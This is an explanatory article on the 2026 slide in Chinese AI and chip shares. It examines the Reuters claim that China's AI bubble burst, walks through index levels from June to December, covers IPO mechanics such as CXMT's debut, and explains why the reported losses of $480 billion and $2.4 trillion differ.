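# The 2026 fall in Chinese AI shares and the claim that China's AI bubble burst

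## What did the reports of a burst AI bubble in China say?

In the two years to the end of June 2026, investors bid up the shares of Chinese companies that make AI chips, data-centre parts and robots. The shares then fell, and by late October the STAR 50, an index of large technology and chip companies on the Shanghai stock exchange, had lost about 40% in less than four months. On 26 October the news agency Reuters published an analysis headlined "In China, the AI bubble has already burst". Within two weeks, news sites in India, the United States, Taiwan and Russia had repeated the claim.

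In finance, a bubble usually means that prices are well above what expected earnings can justify because buyers expect to resell at even higher prices. The claim that China's AI bubble burst is therefore about share prices, which need not move with company earnings or technical progress in AI. In *If China AI Is So Great, Why Aren't Its Tech Stocks?*, a Bloomberg opinion column from March, Ren (2026) contrasted the weakness of Chinese technology shares with the success of Chinese developers in producing some of the world's most competitive language models.

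### The Reuters analysis and the articles that followed it

Two Singapore outlets, The Straits Times and AsiaOne, reprinted the Reuters analysis almost word for word, both under the title *In China, the AI bubble has already burst* (2026). According to the analysis, the STAR 50's fall had erased about $480 billion in market value. It cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI companies made up 42% of the combined market value of Chinese shares on the mainland and in Hong Kong, and 57% of the trading in them. It also reported that shares in the robot maker Unitree had halved since they began trading in August, and that shares in the chipmakers MetaX and Moore Threads had halved since July. Shares in Zhongji Innolight and Eoptolink, which make optical parts for data centres, were down roughly 60% from their highs.

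Reuters found no obvious trigger for the selling. Traders mentioned high prices, tax bills and the threat that the US or other countries would ban Chinese equipment from their data centres. Reuters relied on two things to call the market a "bubble", the shares' very high prices relative to profits and the opinions of three fund managers in Beijing and Shanghai. One of them, Dong Baozhen, spoke of a "speculative crazy bull" market. Reuters did not estimate what the shares should be worth. But it also reported that Goldman Sachs had just put Innolight and the memory-chip maker CXMT on a list of recommended Chinese AI shares, and that William Bratton, a strategist at BNP Paribas Securities, saw buying opportunities for careful investors.

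*Has China's AI bubble already burst?* (D'Silva, 2026), an explainer in the Indian newsletter Finshots, appeared a week later. Most of its facts about the Chinese market match those in the Reuters analysis, including the 40% fall, the 42% and 57% figures, the rush for Unitree shares and the collapse of the two optical companies. D'Silva links the $480 billion figure to the Indian newspaper Mint, but Reuters had already published it. Reuters gave Goldman's 42% and 57% as the position in late October, after the fall, whereas Finshots uses them to describe the height of the rally and doesn't name Goldman. Reuters also quoted Chen Wensheng, a small-business owner from Hainan who had bought shares because companies such as Unitree seemed to have official support. Finshots turned this into a general account of why the bubble formed, in which state funds poured money into the sector and millions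 of small traders took that as a sign of approval.

Two of the additions in D'Silva's explainer do concern Chinese companies. First, it cites a report by the Indian news site Firstpost that Unitree's net profit fell 17% in its first results after listing, as research and development costs doubled. Second, it compares AI with China's solar and electric-car industries, where subsidies drew in too many producers and price wars followed. A fund manager in the Reuters analysis had also predicted a price war, but without citing those earlier examples.

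Much of the rest of the new material is about the United States. D'Silva cites $3.7 trillion in debt and lease commitments at large cloud companies and chipmakers, and an estimate that the AI industry needs around $600 billion a year in revenue to earn an adequate return on its hardware, while customers are expected to spend $64 billion. D'Silva also draws a comparison with the laying of too much fibre-optic cable in the 1990s. These figures may be a reason to worry about Amazon or Microsoft, but they are poor evidence about a Shanghai chipmaker, which has different customers, costs and lenders.

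*Why China's AI bubble is bursting* (Schwartz, 2026), an explainer that The Week published on 6 November, credits its sources more openly. It quotes Reuters by name for the crash, the $480 billion and the "ill omen" for world markets. It then cites the Financial Times on how Chinese AI developers make money, which Reuters had barely covered. American companies mostly charge for access to models they keep private. Chinese developers more often release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run, and charge for computing power instead. According to the Financial Times, as Schwartz quotes it, this has led to "intense price competition" and doubt about whether revenue can pay for ever more powerful models. This is a new argument from a different newsroom, so it adds more to the case than repeating the 40% figure would.

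The other reports add little to the Reuters article. Slashdot's *In China, the AI Bubble Has Already Burst* (2026) is an extract from it under the same headline. *Пузырь лопнул с треском* (2026), on the Russian site Life.ru, credits Reuters for the same two figures. Chang (2026) also gives them in *China AI stock bubble bursts as STAR 50 plunges 40%*, for the Taiwanese trade paper Digitimes. *China's Stock Market Has Lost $2.4 Trillion* (2026), on ChinaTechNews.com, has some market data of its own, but it reuses the Goldman estimate and Dong's remark about the bubble and leaves out the analysts who saw reasons to buy. A month after the Reuters article, Davidsen (2026) wrote in *Herhjemme diskuterer vi AI-boblen*, for the Danish daily Jyllands-Posten, that the Chinese bubble had burst because AI was not yet earning back the huge investments in it.

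So the number of headlines is a poor guide to how many people investigated the matter. Anyone can check the fall itself, since exchange prices are public. *China's AI Bubble Has Burst* (Faisal, 2026) also repeated Bloomberg figures in late November that show very large losses across three Chinese technology indexes. But repeating the claim that there was a bubble, or the explanations of why it burst, adds no evidence for them. Even Faisal gives the same numbers for the STAR 50's price-earnings ratio that Reuters had printed a month earlier, although Chinese technology shares had fallen further since then.

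The word "bubble" was already in use before Reuters used it. On 29 June, close to the peak, TechCentral.ie's *Chinese hedge funds warn of ‘super bubble’ in the AI sector* (2026) described an investor note, obtained by Bloomberg, from the Chinese fund Wealspring Asset, whose head, Yang Dong, was known for predicting the market peak of 2007. The note warned about AI shares worldwide, not China's in particular. Some coverage in October was also less alarming than the headlines. Analysts in CNA's *Has China’s AI bubble burst?* (2026) thought the downturn did not necessarily mean trouble for China's AI ambitions or for the global market.

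### The markets and their indexes

Shares in Chinese companies trade mainly in two places. A-shares trade on the mainland, in Shanghai and Shenzhen. H-shares, in the broad sense used here, are Chinese companies' shares that trade in Hong Kong, where foreign investors have easier access. Some companies have both, including SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, whose A-shares and H-shares often trade at quite different prices. An index tracks the combined price of a chosen set of shares, so two indexes of "Chinese tech" can move very differently.

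| Index | What it contains |
|---|---|
| STAR 50 | The 50 largest sufficiently traded companies on the STAR Market, the board for science and technology companies that Shanghai opened in 2019 |
| STAR Composite | A much wider selection of STAR Market shares |
| ChiNext | Companies on Shenzhen's board for growth companies, with many makers of AI hardware, including Innolight and Eoptolink |
| CSI 300 | 300 large companies from Shanghai and Shenzhen in all industries, banks and consumer brands among them |
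| Hang Seng Tech | Large technology companies that trade in Hong Kong, such as Tencent, Alibaba and Meituan |

Small investors matter more in mainland China than in most large stock markets. Reuters calls the market "dominated by small investors" but gives no figure, and D'Silva writes that individuals play a major role in trading. Investors' share of trading can differ from their share of ownership, because a person who buys and sells every week accounts for far more turnover than a fund that holds the same sum for a year. The person therefore has more influence on day-to-day prices.

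According to Goldman, AI shares made up 42% of the market's value but 57% of trading, so each yuan's worth of AI shares changed hands nearly twice as often as a yuan's worth of other shares. These percentages don't show who was trading. Reuters did not say which companies Goldman counts as AI companies, but a category covering 42% of the market's value must be broad.

### Price-earnings ratios and drawdowns

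Reuters put the trailing price-earnings ratio of the STAR 50 at around 100, down from a high of nearly 250. At a ratio of 100, a buyer pays 100 yuan for each yuan of profit the companies made in the past year. Reuters put the ratio of the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies on the American Nasdaq exchange, at 30.

*China's Stock Market Has Lost $2.4 Trillion* explains the price-to-earnings ratio as the number of years of current profit that investors are paying for. That holds only if profit stays the same. If a company's profit doubles every year for three years, a share bought at 100 times earnings ends up costing 12.5 times the new annual profit, which would be cheap. A high ratio therefore shows how much growth investors expect, but judging whether that expectation is reasonable takes other evidence. The comparison with the Nasdaq 100 also needs care, because that index is full of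 mature companies with enormous profits, while many STAR Market companies are young and earn little. When a company's profit is close to zero, its ratio can be huge at almost any share price.

A 40% fall in price alone would have cut the ratio in the Reuters figures from 250 to 150, not to 100. For the ratio to reach 100, the trailing profits of the companies in the index would also have had to rise by about half. Profits may have risen that much, the membership of the index may have changed, or the ratio may have peaked on a different day from the price. Reuters did not explain the difference, so the drop from 250 to 100 does not measure how far prices fell.

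A drawdown is the percentage fall from the latest peak. A drawdown of at least 20% is conventionally called a bear market, and *China's Stock Market Has Lost $2.4 Trillion* reports that the CSI 300 entered one on 22 October. Recovering from a drawdown takes a larger percentage rise than the fall itself. A share that has fallen 40% must rise by two-thirds to regain its peak, and one that has fallen 60% must rise by 150%. Drawdowns also exclude gains made before the peak, so someone who bought early in a long rally may still be in profit after a 40% drawdown, though someone who bought in the last week of June has lost 40%.

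D'Silva's explainer says that the Nasdaq had "barely flinched". A week earlier, Reuters had reported that the index was down 6%, by the same measure, from a record high three weeks before, with AI shares leading the fall. That is small next to 40%, and Reuters called it a "mere prick". But investors notice a 6% fall in three weeks, so "barely flinched" is too strong unless the index recovered in the following week. The phrase also fits poorly with the explainer's report that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had just lost nearly $500 billion in market value.

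### What the STAR 50 leaves out

D'Silva calls the STAR 50 China's main index of AI stocks. Reuters was more accurate with "AI and semiconductor leaders", and *China's Stock Market Has Lost $2.4 Trillion* was more accurate still with "50 large tech and chip companies". Companies qualify for the index by their size and by trading on the STAR Market, whether or not they have anything to do with AI. Chipmakers weigh heavily in it, and many of their chips go into phones, cars and household appliances. The STAR Market also lists drug developers and makers of medical and solar equipment.

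Most of the companies best known for Chinese AI models are not listed in mainland China. Tencent trades in Hong Kong, and Alibaba trades in both Hong Kong and New York. Alibaba develops the Qwen models through its cloud subsidiary, according to the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies (BOFIT, 2026). Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad, and MiniMax both went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, were still private when the year began, so they had no publicly traded shares that could fall.

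When The Business Times published *China misses out on AI boom* (2026) on 30 June, around the time the STAR 50 peaked, Tencent and Alibaba had each already fallen more than 29%, a combined loss of $337 billion in market value. The MSCI China index, a broad measure popular with foreign investors, was down 15%. Zhipu, by contrast, rose to record highs in the first half of the year, according to Faisal. Some of the biggest spenders on Chinese AI were therefore losing value while the chip shares were still climbing, which complicates the story of a single AI bubble that swelled until June and then burst.

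It also weakens the link between the two halves of The Week's explainer. The $480 billion is a loss on an index made up largely of chip and hardware companies, while the argument about open-weight models and price competition concerns model developers. Trouble among developers can spread to chipmakers, because developers buy chips, but showing this would require evidence of falling orders.

### Who lost the $480 billion

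According to the subheading of Schwartz's explainer, China's bet on AI "has created billions in losses". The $480 billion is a fall in market value. Market value is the latest share price multiplied by the number of shares. The figure doesn't measure companies' business losses or wasted spending by Beijing, though a reader could take the subheading to mean either.

If a company has a billion shares and the price drops from 100 yuan to 60, its market value falls by 40 billion yuan, even if only a small fraction of the shares changed hands that day. The company still has the same bank balance, sales and factories. Its shareholders bear the loss, which is measured from a peak price that most of them never paid. People who sold near the peak kept the money they received from the buyers, who now hold the cheaper shares. If the 40% fall and the $480 billion loss refer to the same 50 companies,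 those companies were worth about $1.2 trillion at the peak and about $720 billion in late October.

Business losses would show up in company accounts rather than in share prices. Unitree's net profit fell 17%, for instance, but the company still made a profit. A lower share price does make it harder for a company to raise money, because it must give up more of its ownership for the same sum or put off selling shares. Hong Hao of Lotus Asset Management in Hong Kong told Reuters that the fall would stop many companies' plans to list.

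## How did Chinese AI shares climb so high?

New listings had made up a large part of the rise in the market value of Chinese AI companies. In October, Goldman Sachs put the increase since early 2025 at nearly $5 trillion. In *AI重塑中国股市格局！高盛详解中国AI投资双主线*, an article on the news site Wallstreetcn summarizing the bank's report, 赵 attributes about $2.8 trillion of this to rising share prices and about $2 trillion to newly listed companies. A company adds its whole value to the total on the day it lists, so the $2 trillion doesn't measure how much anyone gained.

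### From September 2024 to the end of 2025

The rally began in September 2024, when promises of economic stimulus sent shares soaring, according to the Reuters analysis. Officials were also becoming more supportive of the stock market. Wu Qing, chairman of the market regulator (the CSRC), said that month that the capital market would "serve the recovery of the real economy", according to Nikkei Asia's *China's “national team” battles AI stock rollercoaster*. None of this was specific to AI. AI companies made up only about 20% of the value of Chinese shares in 2024, according to Goldman.

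In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that performed nearly as well as the best American models of the time. Goldman's analysts treat this "DeepSeek moment" as the start of the AI rally. DeepSeek was private, so investors who wanted a stake in Chinese AI had to buy other companies' shares.

The largest gains went to companies that sold abroad. 冯 (2026), in *高盛：AI已改写中国股市格局，相关上市公司创造市值近5万亿美元*, reports Goldman's finding that the roughly 360 Chinese AI companies earning over 40% of their revenue overseas returned 126% from the start of 2025 to June 2026. That was 84 percentage points more than companies that sold mainly within China, which returned about 42%. The exporters mostly make power equipment and parts for AI infrastructure, and investors bought their shares because they expected AI spending overseas to grow. Much of the rise in Chinese AI shares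 therefore depended on foreign customers' spending.

Moore Threads and MetaX, which design AI chips, went public in late 2025. Investors who bought their shares were making a different bet, that Chinese customers would buy Chinese chips. Moore Threads rose about 400% on its first day of trading and MetaX about 700%, which drew a lot of attention to new listings.

### April to June 2026

The STAR 50 closed at its peak of 2,207.86 on 30 June, according to 第一财经's *今日股市0630丨科创50指数半年大涨超60% 下半年是否仍有空间？* (2026). 财联社's *A股半年收官！科创50指数半年大涨超64%，科技股一骑绝尘* (2026) gives its gain for the half-year as just over 64%. Free Press Journal's *China's Equity Market Plunges 40% As Chipmakers Lose Half Their Value* puts the gain for April to June alone at about 75%, which is larger because the index fell by about 6% in the first three months of the year. The table gives the main levels, and those with "about" are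 calculated from reported percentage changes.

| Date in 2026 | STAR 50 |
|---|---|
| Start of the year | about 1,345 |
| End of March | about 1,260 |
| 25 May | close to 1,900 |
| 26 June, mid-morning | 1,983, down 4% on the day |
| 29 June | about 2,126, a record |
| 30 June | 2,207.86, the peak |

The index fell sharply at times during its climb. It dropped 5% on 1 June, a week after nearing 1,900, according to headlines collected in 第一财经's *科创50指数午后跌幅扩大至1%* (2026). It fell 4% on the morning of 26 June, according to 每日经济新闻's *科创50指数跌幅扩大至4%* (2026). The index then rose by almost 9% over the next two trading days, the last two of the rally. On the first of those days, Zhang (2026) reported in *Why brokers believe China’s AI-driven stock run will find fresh legs* that Chinese and foreign banks expected further gains.

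Free Press Journal notes that the STAR 50 beat South Korea's main index, the Kospi, in the second quarter. The margin was narrow, and the Kospi itself rose about 68%, its best quarter since 1998, according to 每日经济新闻's *韩国KOSPI指数二季度涨约68%* (2026). Over the first half of the year the Kospi was well ahead, gaining 101.1% according to the Korean newspaper Edaily's *상반기 기술주 최대 승자, 미국 아니었다…그럼 누구?* (2026). Shares in SK Hynix, a South Korean memory-chip maker, roughly quadrupled. Chip shares soared in both countries at the same time, so causes specific to China cannot explain the whole rise.

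Company results gave buyers some encouragement. *‘Big Short’ 2.0?* (Wu, 2026) reported that revenue was growing much faster at the Chinese chip designers Moore Threads and Hygon. The market value of the AI chipmaker Cambricon briefly passed 1 trillion yuan ($147 billion). Foreign investors were also buying, and their holdings of mainland shares through the trading link with Hong Kong reached a record 3.13 trillion yuan at the end of June, according to *Chinese hard tech giants see market value surge* (Wu, 2026).

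Most mainland shares fell in the half-year, even as the STAR 50 soared. 财联社 reports that the median share fell about 14%. Over a hundred shares at least tripled, many of them in chips and circuit boards, while the shares of well-known liquor makers slumped. The Hong Kong market, where few AI hardware companies trade, fell 11% (Zhang, 2026, *Hong Kong shares drop 11% in first half on Fed pivot*).

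### How a new share can rise 700% in a day

A company that goes public first sells shares at a fixed offer price, and trading starts some days later. The first-day gain compares the closing price with the offer price. An investor who bought 10,000 yuan of Moore Threads shares at the offer price held about 50,000 yuan's worth at the end of the first day, and the same investment in MetaX grew to about 80,000 yuan. The companies received only the offer price, so MetaX would have raised about eight times as much if it could have sold the same shares at their first-day closing price.

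On the STAR Market, a lottery decides which small investors can buy shares at the offer price, and most applicants get none. Those who miss out can buy only once trading starts, from the few owners who are free to sell.

When the memory-chip maker CXMT listed in July 2026, only 6.73% of its shares could trade at first, according to CXMT's listing announcement (2026). Existing shareholders had to wait one or three years before selling. Large investors such as funds, which bid for new shares separately from the public, had to keep 70% of their allotment for six months. When so few shares are for sale, a modest amount of buying can raise the price sharply.

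Normally a STAR Market share can rise or fall by at most 20% a day, but this limit doesn't apply during a new share's first five trading days. If it had applied from the start, Moore Threads would have needed at least nine trading days to rise 400%, and MetaX twelve to rise 700%. Buyers would have had time to reconsider, although repeated 20% gains might also have attracted more buyers.

A low offer price also leaves room for a big jump, and CXMT's shares jumped after the offering partly because their price of 8.66 yuan was very low. The company expected to earn 50 to 57 billion yuan in the first half of 2026. If it kept that up for a full year, the offer price would be less than six times annual profit per share. The price was 278 times profit per share for 2025, but the company had only just begun to make money. Buyers could not count on a full year of profits at the 2026 rate, because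 memory-chip profits swing widely and CXMT had lost money in both 2023 and 2024.

### CXMT's debut

CXMT began trading on 27 July, four weeks after the STAR 50 had peaked. It raised 57.9 billion yuan, about $8.5 billion, in the largest share sale in the STAR Market's history. Xinhua's *China's memory chipmaker CXMT surges 531 pct in record-breaking debut* (2026) reports over 66 billion yuan, which appears to include extra shares that the banks running the sale had the option to sell.

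More than 9.4 million accounts entered the lottery for CXMT shares (莫, 2026, *长鑫科技晋身3.27万亿市值新股王*). Only 0.47% of applications won, which was still a record high for the STAR Market. A winning lot of 500 shares cost 4,330 yuan. By the close the shares had risen 466% to 49 yuan, a gain of about 20,000 yuan per lot. That made CXMT worth 3.28 trillion yuan, more than any other company on the mainland market, including the state-owned bank ICBC, but the shares that could be traded were worth only about 221 billion yuan.

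Almost all of the gain came before normal trading began. The opening auction, which matches orders built up overnight, set the first price at 49.50 yuan. Anyone who bought at that price was down 1% by the close, and anyone who bought at the day's high of 55.03 yuan was down 11%. The profit went to people and funds that had bought at the offer price. Many of them sold at once, and about two-thirds of the tradable shares changed hands that day. One lottery winner in Hefei, CXMT's home city, sold for a profit of 18,000 yuan, according to *长鑫科技上市首日暴涨超500%，有人竞价就跑了有人选择留一半看看* (阎, 2026).

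The China Securities Journal's *长鑫科技上市首日：在“刚刚好”中寻求新样本* (2026) nevertheless called the debut "just right", because the price had barely moved after the open. It said the usual problem with new listings is that traders with very large sums push up the price, sometimes with fake orders or by trading with themselves, and sell once small investors have followed them in.

### How the rally fed on itself

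A first-day gain of several hundred percent attracts investors to the next listing. Soon after CXMT's debut, small investors ordered 8,000 times the shares available to them in Unitree's public offering. Rising prices can also attract buyers to shares that have traded for years, and their orders raise prices further, though more slowly.

Loans strengthen this effect. In January 2026 regulators raised the minimum margin for share loans to 100%, Nikkei Asia reports, so an investor had to put up at least 100 yuan to borrow 100. An investor who did this could buy 200 yuan of shares. If the price then rose by 30%, the shares would be worth 260 yuan and the investor's own stake would grow from 100 yuan to 160. Leaving aside interest and the broker's own rules, the investor could then borrow another 60 yuan to buy more. If the price fell by 30% instead, the stake would shrink to 40 yuan, and the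 broker might demand more money or sell the shares.

The steepest part of the rally began in April, despite the stricter rule and sales by state-backed investors, who, according to Reuters, sold into rallies to restrain them. In a report summarised in 信報's *大行報告丨高盛:國際投資者對中國AI股票配置明顯不足*, Goldman said Chinese AI shares as a whole were not in a bubble. But it found signs of overheating in chip shares, and warned that the risks from borrowing and from concentration in a few shares were growing worryingly fast. This suggests that borrowed money contributed to the rise, but doesn't show how much.

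Index funds also add to the demand when savers put new money into them. Such a fund holds the shares in an index in proportion to their market value, usually counting only the shares that can trade. If a share doubles in price, its part of the fund grows without the fund having to buy more. But when new money comes in, the manager has to divide it by the current weights. If a chipmaker's weight in the index has grown from 5% to 10%, 10 yuan of each new 100 has to go into its shares, up from 5, whatever their price.

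Index funds must also buy a company's shares when it joins the index they follow. According to *长鑫科技上市首日哪些数据刷A股纪录？* (赵, 2026), a new company can enter the STAR 50 early if its average market value ranks in the STAR Market's top five and it has traded for more than three months. A company that lists at a very high price therefore has a better chance of early entry. CXMT's wait ran until late October, so funds that follow the STAR 50 did not need to buy it during its debut.

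Leo Wang, a partner at Qianchuang Capital in Beijing, told Reuters that the emphasis on technology companies' weight in major indexes had distorted how people invested. He said it "created a severe bubble in certain sectors and a serious drain on others". The fall in the median share fits this account. But Nikkei Asia gives low spending by Chinese households as another reason for the shrinking weight of consumer and property companies, so liquor makers could have lost value even if nobody had sold their shares to buy chip shares.

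### What Goldman counts as an AI share

Goldman's figures of 42% of market value and 57% of trading depend on a very long list of AI companies. 冯 reports that the list has more than 3,000 companies, over 1,700 of them worth more than $100 million. Goldman sorts the list into five groups: power, chips, infrastructure, AI models and applications.

Goldman's portfolio of 50 recommended Chinese AI shares, as printed in 金融界's *高盛更新“中国精选AI组合”名单* (2026), includes obvious choices such as Cambricon and Zhipu, but also the carmaker BYD, the battery maker CATL, the computer maker Lenovo and WuXi AppTec, which does research for drug companies. Only 58% of the 50 companies' revenue comes directly from AI-related business, according to 赵's summary of the Goldman report. Developers of AI models make up 1.2% of the portfolio, compared with 36% for chips.

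Goldman put AI shares at 20% of the market in 2024 and 42% in October 2026. If it used the same list for both years, that is a large rise. With the total value of all other shares unchanged, AI shares, including new listings, would have had to almost triple in value to reach 42%.

But Goldman hasn't measured the sector the same way in every report. In early July, it valued China's AI companies at about $4 trillion, according to 财联社's *高盛发声：做多中国AI价值链* (2026). In its October report, it valued them at $7.6 trillion, after weighting each company by how much of its business involves AI. Share prices had fallen in between, and CXMT's listing added only about half a trillion dollars, so most of the difference must come from how Goldman counted. Companies in the chip business, a much narrower group, were worth $2.1 trillion in mid-August, according to the data provider Wind.

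## How far did the shares fall, and when?

By 26 November the STAR 50 had fallen to about 1,170, which was 47% below its 30 June peak. ChiNext, the Shenzhen index with many makers of AI hardware, had lost half its value over the same period. The CSI 300, which also includes banks and consumer brands, was 23% below its own peak. Prices jumped on 27 November, but a week later the STAR 50 was still 38% below its peak.

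The table shows closing levels. It includes the Shanghai Composite, an index of nearly all shares listed in Shanghai. Figures marked "about" come from reported percentage changes.

| Date in 2026 | STAR 50 | ChiNext | CSI 300 | Shanghai Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 June | – | – | 5,059.66 (peak) | – |
| 30 June | 2,207.86 (peak) | 4,342.71 | – | 4,094.40 |
| 2 July | 1,987.29 | 4,017.27 | – | 4,028.90 |
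| 21 September | – | 3,399.59 | 4,539.57 | 3,949.91 |
| 28 September | – | 3,139.82 | 4,340.76 | 3,823.62 |
| 19 October | about 1,330 | – | 4,174.53 | 3,730.92 |
| 22 October | – | – | 4,036.30 | – |
| 26 November | about 1,170 | about 2,190 | about 3,900 | about 3,477 |
| 27 November | about 1,346 | about 2,444 | 4,063.06 | 3,606.49 |
| 3 December | 1,383.20 | 2,464.51 | 4,059.93 | 3,664.02 |
| 4 December | about 1,361 | about 2,354 | – | about 3,619 |

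### When did prices peak?

Accounts of the crash differ on whether the peak came in June or July. Judging by closing levels, the STAR 50 peaked on 30 June. It fell 2.5% the next day and another 7.7% on 2 July.

The index is unlikely to have climbed much higher later in July. According to China Economic Review's *STOCK MARKET REVIEW* (2026), by 19 October it had fallen nearly 40% since June and had lost all its gains for the year. It had started the year at about 1,345. To end up below that after losing less than 40%, it must have fallen from below about 2,240, which is only 1.5% above the close on 30 June.

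Other measures peaked earlier. The CSI 300 closed at its highest on 22 June, according to EconoTimes' *China’s CSI 300 Enters Bear Market After 20.2% Drop From June Peak* (2026). The combined value of all mainland shares peaked in May, according to a Bloomberg estimate in EconoTimes' *Bloomberg Estimates $2.4 Trillion Loss in China’s Mainland Share-Market Value* (2026). So the market as a whole was losing value while chip shares were still rising.

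### July to September

At first, the selling was limited to a few industries. On 1 July the chip designers Cambricon, Moore Threads and MetaX each fell more than 5%, but over 4,300 shares rose, including those of brokers and insurers, according to 金融界. The Shanghai Composite gained 0.4%.

The next day was worse, with more than 3,100 shares falling and NAURA, which makes equipment for chip factories, dropping by the maximum that exchange rules allow in a day. 金融界 reported that some robot, drug and metal companies still made strong gains. The STAR 50 had lost 10% in two days, but it had risen so fast in late June that the loss only took it back to about its 24 June close, which 每日经济新闻 gave as 1,989.43.

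A much larger sell-off followed in the second half of the month. In *[Capital Focus] When Stock Prices Fall, the State Steps In*, an article for the Korean newspaper Edaily, Won (2026) reports that shares in Shanghai and Shenzhen lost about 10 trillion yuan of market value in two weeks. Technology shares fell especially sharply, and state-backed investors stepped in to buy. CXMT made its record-breaking debut during the same two weeks, so buyers were paying very high prices for a new chip share while older ones fell.

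By 14 September ChiNext was at 3,285.58, down 24% since the end of June. It then gained 3.5% in a week, as investors hoped a meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping would ease tensions. The CSI 300 rose only 0.7% over the same week, according to China Economic Review.

This was a brief rally in growth shares rather than a recovery of the whole market. The CSI 300 fell for a record 12 weeks in a row up to the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *China’s CSI 300 Posts Record 12-Week Losing Streak in October* (2026), so the first of those weeks ended on 14 August. The gain in September doesn't contradict this, because China Economic Review measured from Monday to Monday, whereas weekly falls are normally measured from Friday to Friday. Its figure therefore included the rise on Monday 21 September, which a Friday-to-Friday count puts in the following week.

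### After the US-China summit

The September rally ended with the summit. On Monday 28 September, the first trading day after the week of the summit, ChiNext fell 4.5% and the STAR 50 fell 4.1%. ChiNext was then 7.6% lower than a week earlier, and the CSI 300 was 4.4% lower, according to China Economic Review. In Hong Kong, the main Hang Seng index rose 0.5% that Monday, although it had lost 1.6% over the week.

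ChiNext's losses were as severe after the summit as before it. The index fell 28% between 30 June and 28 September, then another 30% by 26 November. The total fall was 50%, less than the sum of the two, because the 30% is measured from the lower September level.

By 19 October the CSI 300 had fallen for ten weeks in a row. Some of those weekly falls must have been small, because the index lost about 7% from 14 September to 19 October.

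On 22 October the index closed at 4,036.30, 20.2% below its peak, which put it in a bear market by the usual definition. It gained 1.7% the next day, leaving it about 19% below the peak, but still ended the week lower, according to EconoTimes' *China’s Stock Slide Puts Earnings Forecasts Under Pressure* (2026). It lost 8.5% in October, its worst month since early 2016.

### The low in November

Shares jumped on 4 November, and the CSI 300 finally rose in the week to 6 November. But the gains did not last, and by 26 November the Shanghai Composite had fallen below 3,500. Shares jumped again on 27 November, and the news site 中华网 compared that bigger jump with the one on 4 November.

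The market fell further after the articles about a burst bubble appeared. The CSI 300 had last closed at about 4,105 when Reuters published its analysis on 26 October, and it closed 5% lower, at about 3,900, on 26 November. It was probably closer to 3,970 when the Finshots explainer came out on 2 November, assuming that it had started October near its level of 28 September. The index had begun to rise again by the time The Week's explainer appeared on 6 November. The STAR 50's loss grew from about 40%, according to Reuters, to 47% by 26 November.

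At that point the STAR 50 was 13% below its level at the start of the year. It was also lower than at the end of March, so it had lost all its gains from the steep rally between April and June. An investor who bought a fund tracking the index in January and kept it had been up 64% at the end of June but was now losing money.

The Shanghai Composite fell much less, losing about 15% from 1 July to 26 November. In the 2015 crash, according to Won, the same index fell more than 30% in about a month. The 2026 fall was smaller and slower for the market as a whole, though many technology shares lost at least half their value.

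Trading also shrank, from 3.66 trillion yuan of shares in Shanghai and Shenzhen on 1 July to roughly 1.3 to 1.4 trillion on 26 November. Lower prices explain part of this drop. But even if every share had halved in price, trading the same number of shares would still have come to about 1.8 trillion yuan, so investors must also have traded fewer shares.

### The jump of 27 November

On 27 November the STAR 50 rose 15.07% and ChiNext rose 11.61%. Over 5,300 shares rose, according to 金融界. The CSI 300 rose 4.17%, its largest one-day gain since October 2024, according to *China's State Council meeting calls for greater role by 'national team'* (Liu, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times.

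Most of the rise came in the afternoon. By the midday break the STAR 50 was up 4.43%, according to EconoTimes' *China Growth Shares Advance as Shanghai Composite Moves Above 3,600* (2026). News of a government meeting about the stock market came out just before trading resumed, and the index rose another 10% before the close.

The index's members can normally rise by at most 20% in a day, so for the index to gain 15%, many of the largest companies must have come close to that limit. 金融界 reports that more than 60 chip shares reached their daily limit at some point, and that Cambricon and the chip designer Hygon gained over 15%.

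The shares that had fallen most tended to recover most. Bank shares lagged, according to Xinhua's *China's major stock indexes surge, chip shares rally* (2026), and shares in some companies held for their steady dividends, such as the oil company Sinopec, fell. The broader STAR Composite gained 14.21%, Xinhua reports.

A 15% gain after a large fall makes up for much less of the loss than it may seem, because it applies to the lower level. If an index falls 40%, from 100 to 60, a 15% rise adds only 9 points and brings it to 69, still 31% below its peak. The index would have to rise 67% from 60 to return to 100.

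Before 27 November, the STAR 50 had fallen about 1,038 points, or 47%, from its peak. It regained about 176 points that day, which left it 39% below the peak and needing a 64% rise to get back there. The CSI 300 had its best day in two years but closed only 0.7% above the level at which it had entered a bear market in October.

### Early December

The rally continued for one more trading day, Monday 30 November, when the STAR 50 gained about 5.6% to reach about 1,422. It fell 3.54% on 1 December, which 金融界 described as a cooling of the rebound in technology shares. On 3 December it fell another 1%, although over 3,500 shares in the wider market rose, according to 金融界.

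Selling was much more widespread on 4 December, when over 5,000 shares fell. ChiNext lost 4.48% and the STAR 50 lost 1.6%, while bank and liquor shares rose, according to the financial news site 东方财富网. ChiNext had lost about a third of its gain of 27 November. The STAR 50 was still slightly above its 27 November close and about 1% up since the start of the year.

### Why do the reported losses differ so much?

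The size of the losses in news reports ranges from $480 billion to $2.4 trillion. The figures cover different companies and different periods.

| Reported loss | Source | Shares | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| $480 billion | Reuters | Companies in the STAR 50 | From the peak on 30 June to late October |
| $2.4 trillion | Bloomberg | All mainland shares | From a high in May to late October |
| 10 trillion yuan (about $1.5 trillion) | Won | All shares in Shanghai and Shenzhen | Two weeks from mid-July |

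These figures overlap, so adding them would count some losses more than once. If a STAR 50 company lost value in late July, all three figures could include that loss.

Subtracting the $480 billion from the $2.4 trillion would also not show what all other shares lost, because the two periods start on different dates. The STAR 50 was still close to 1,900 on 25 May. From that day to late October it fell about 30%, compared with 40% from its peak. If its companies were worth about $1.2 trillion at the peak, as the Reuters figures imply, they had lost only around $300 billion since late May, about an eighth of Bloomberg's total.

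Most of the $2.4 trillion was therefore lost on shares outside the STAR 50. Those include shares in AI-related companies such as Innolight and Eoptolink, which are listed on ChiNext. But the total also includes losses at companies with little connection to AI, so it doesn't measure how much AI shares lost.

Won's figure for two weeks in July is about 60% of Bloomberg's total, which suggests that the July sell-off was a large part of the decline. The actual share may not be 60%, because prices also rose at times and the two sources may have calculated market value differently.

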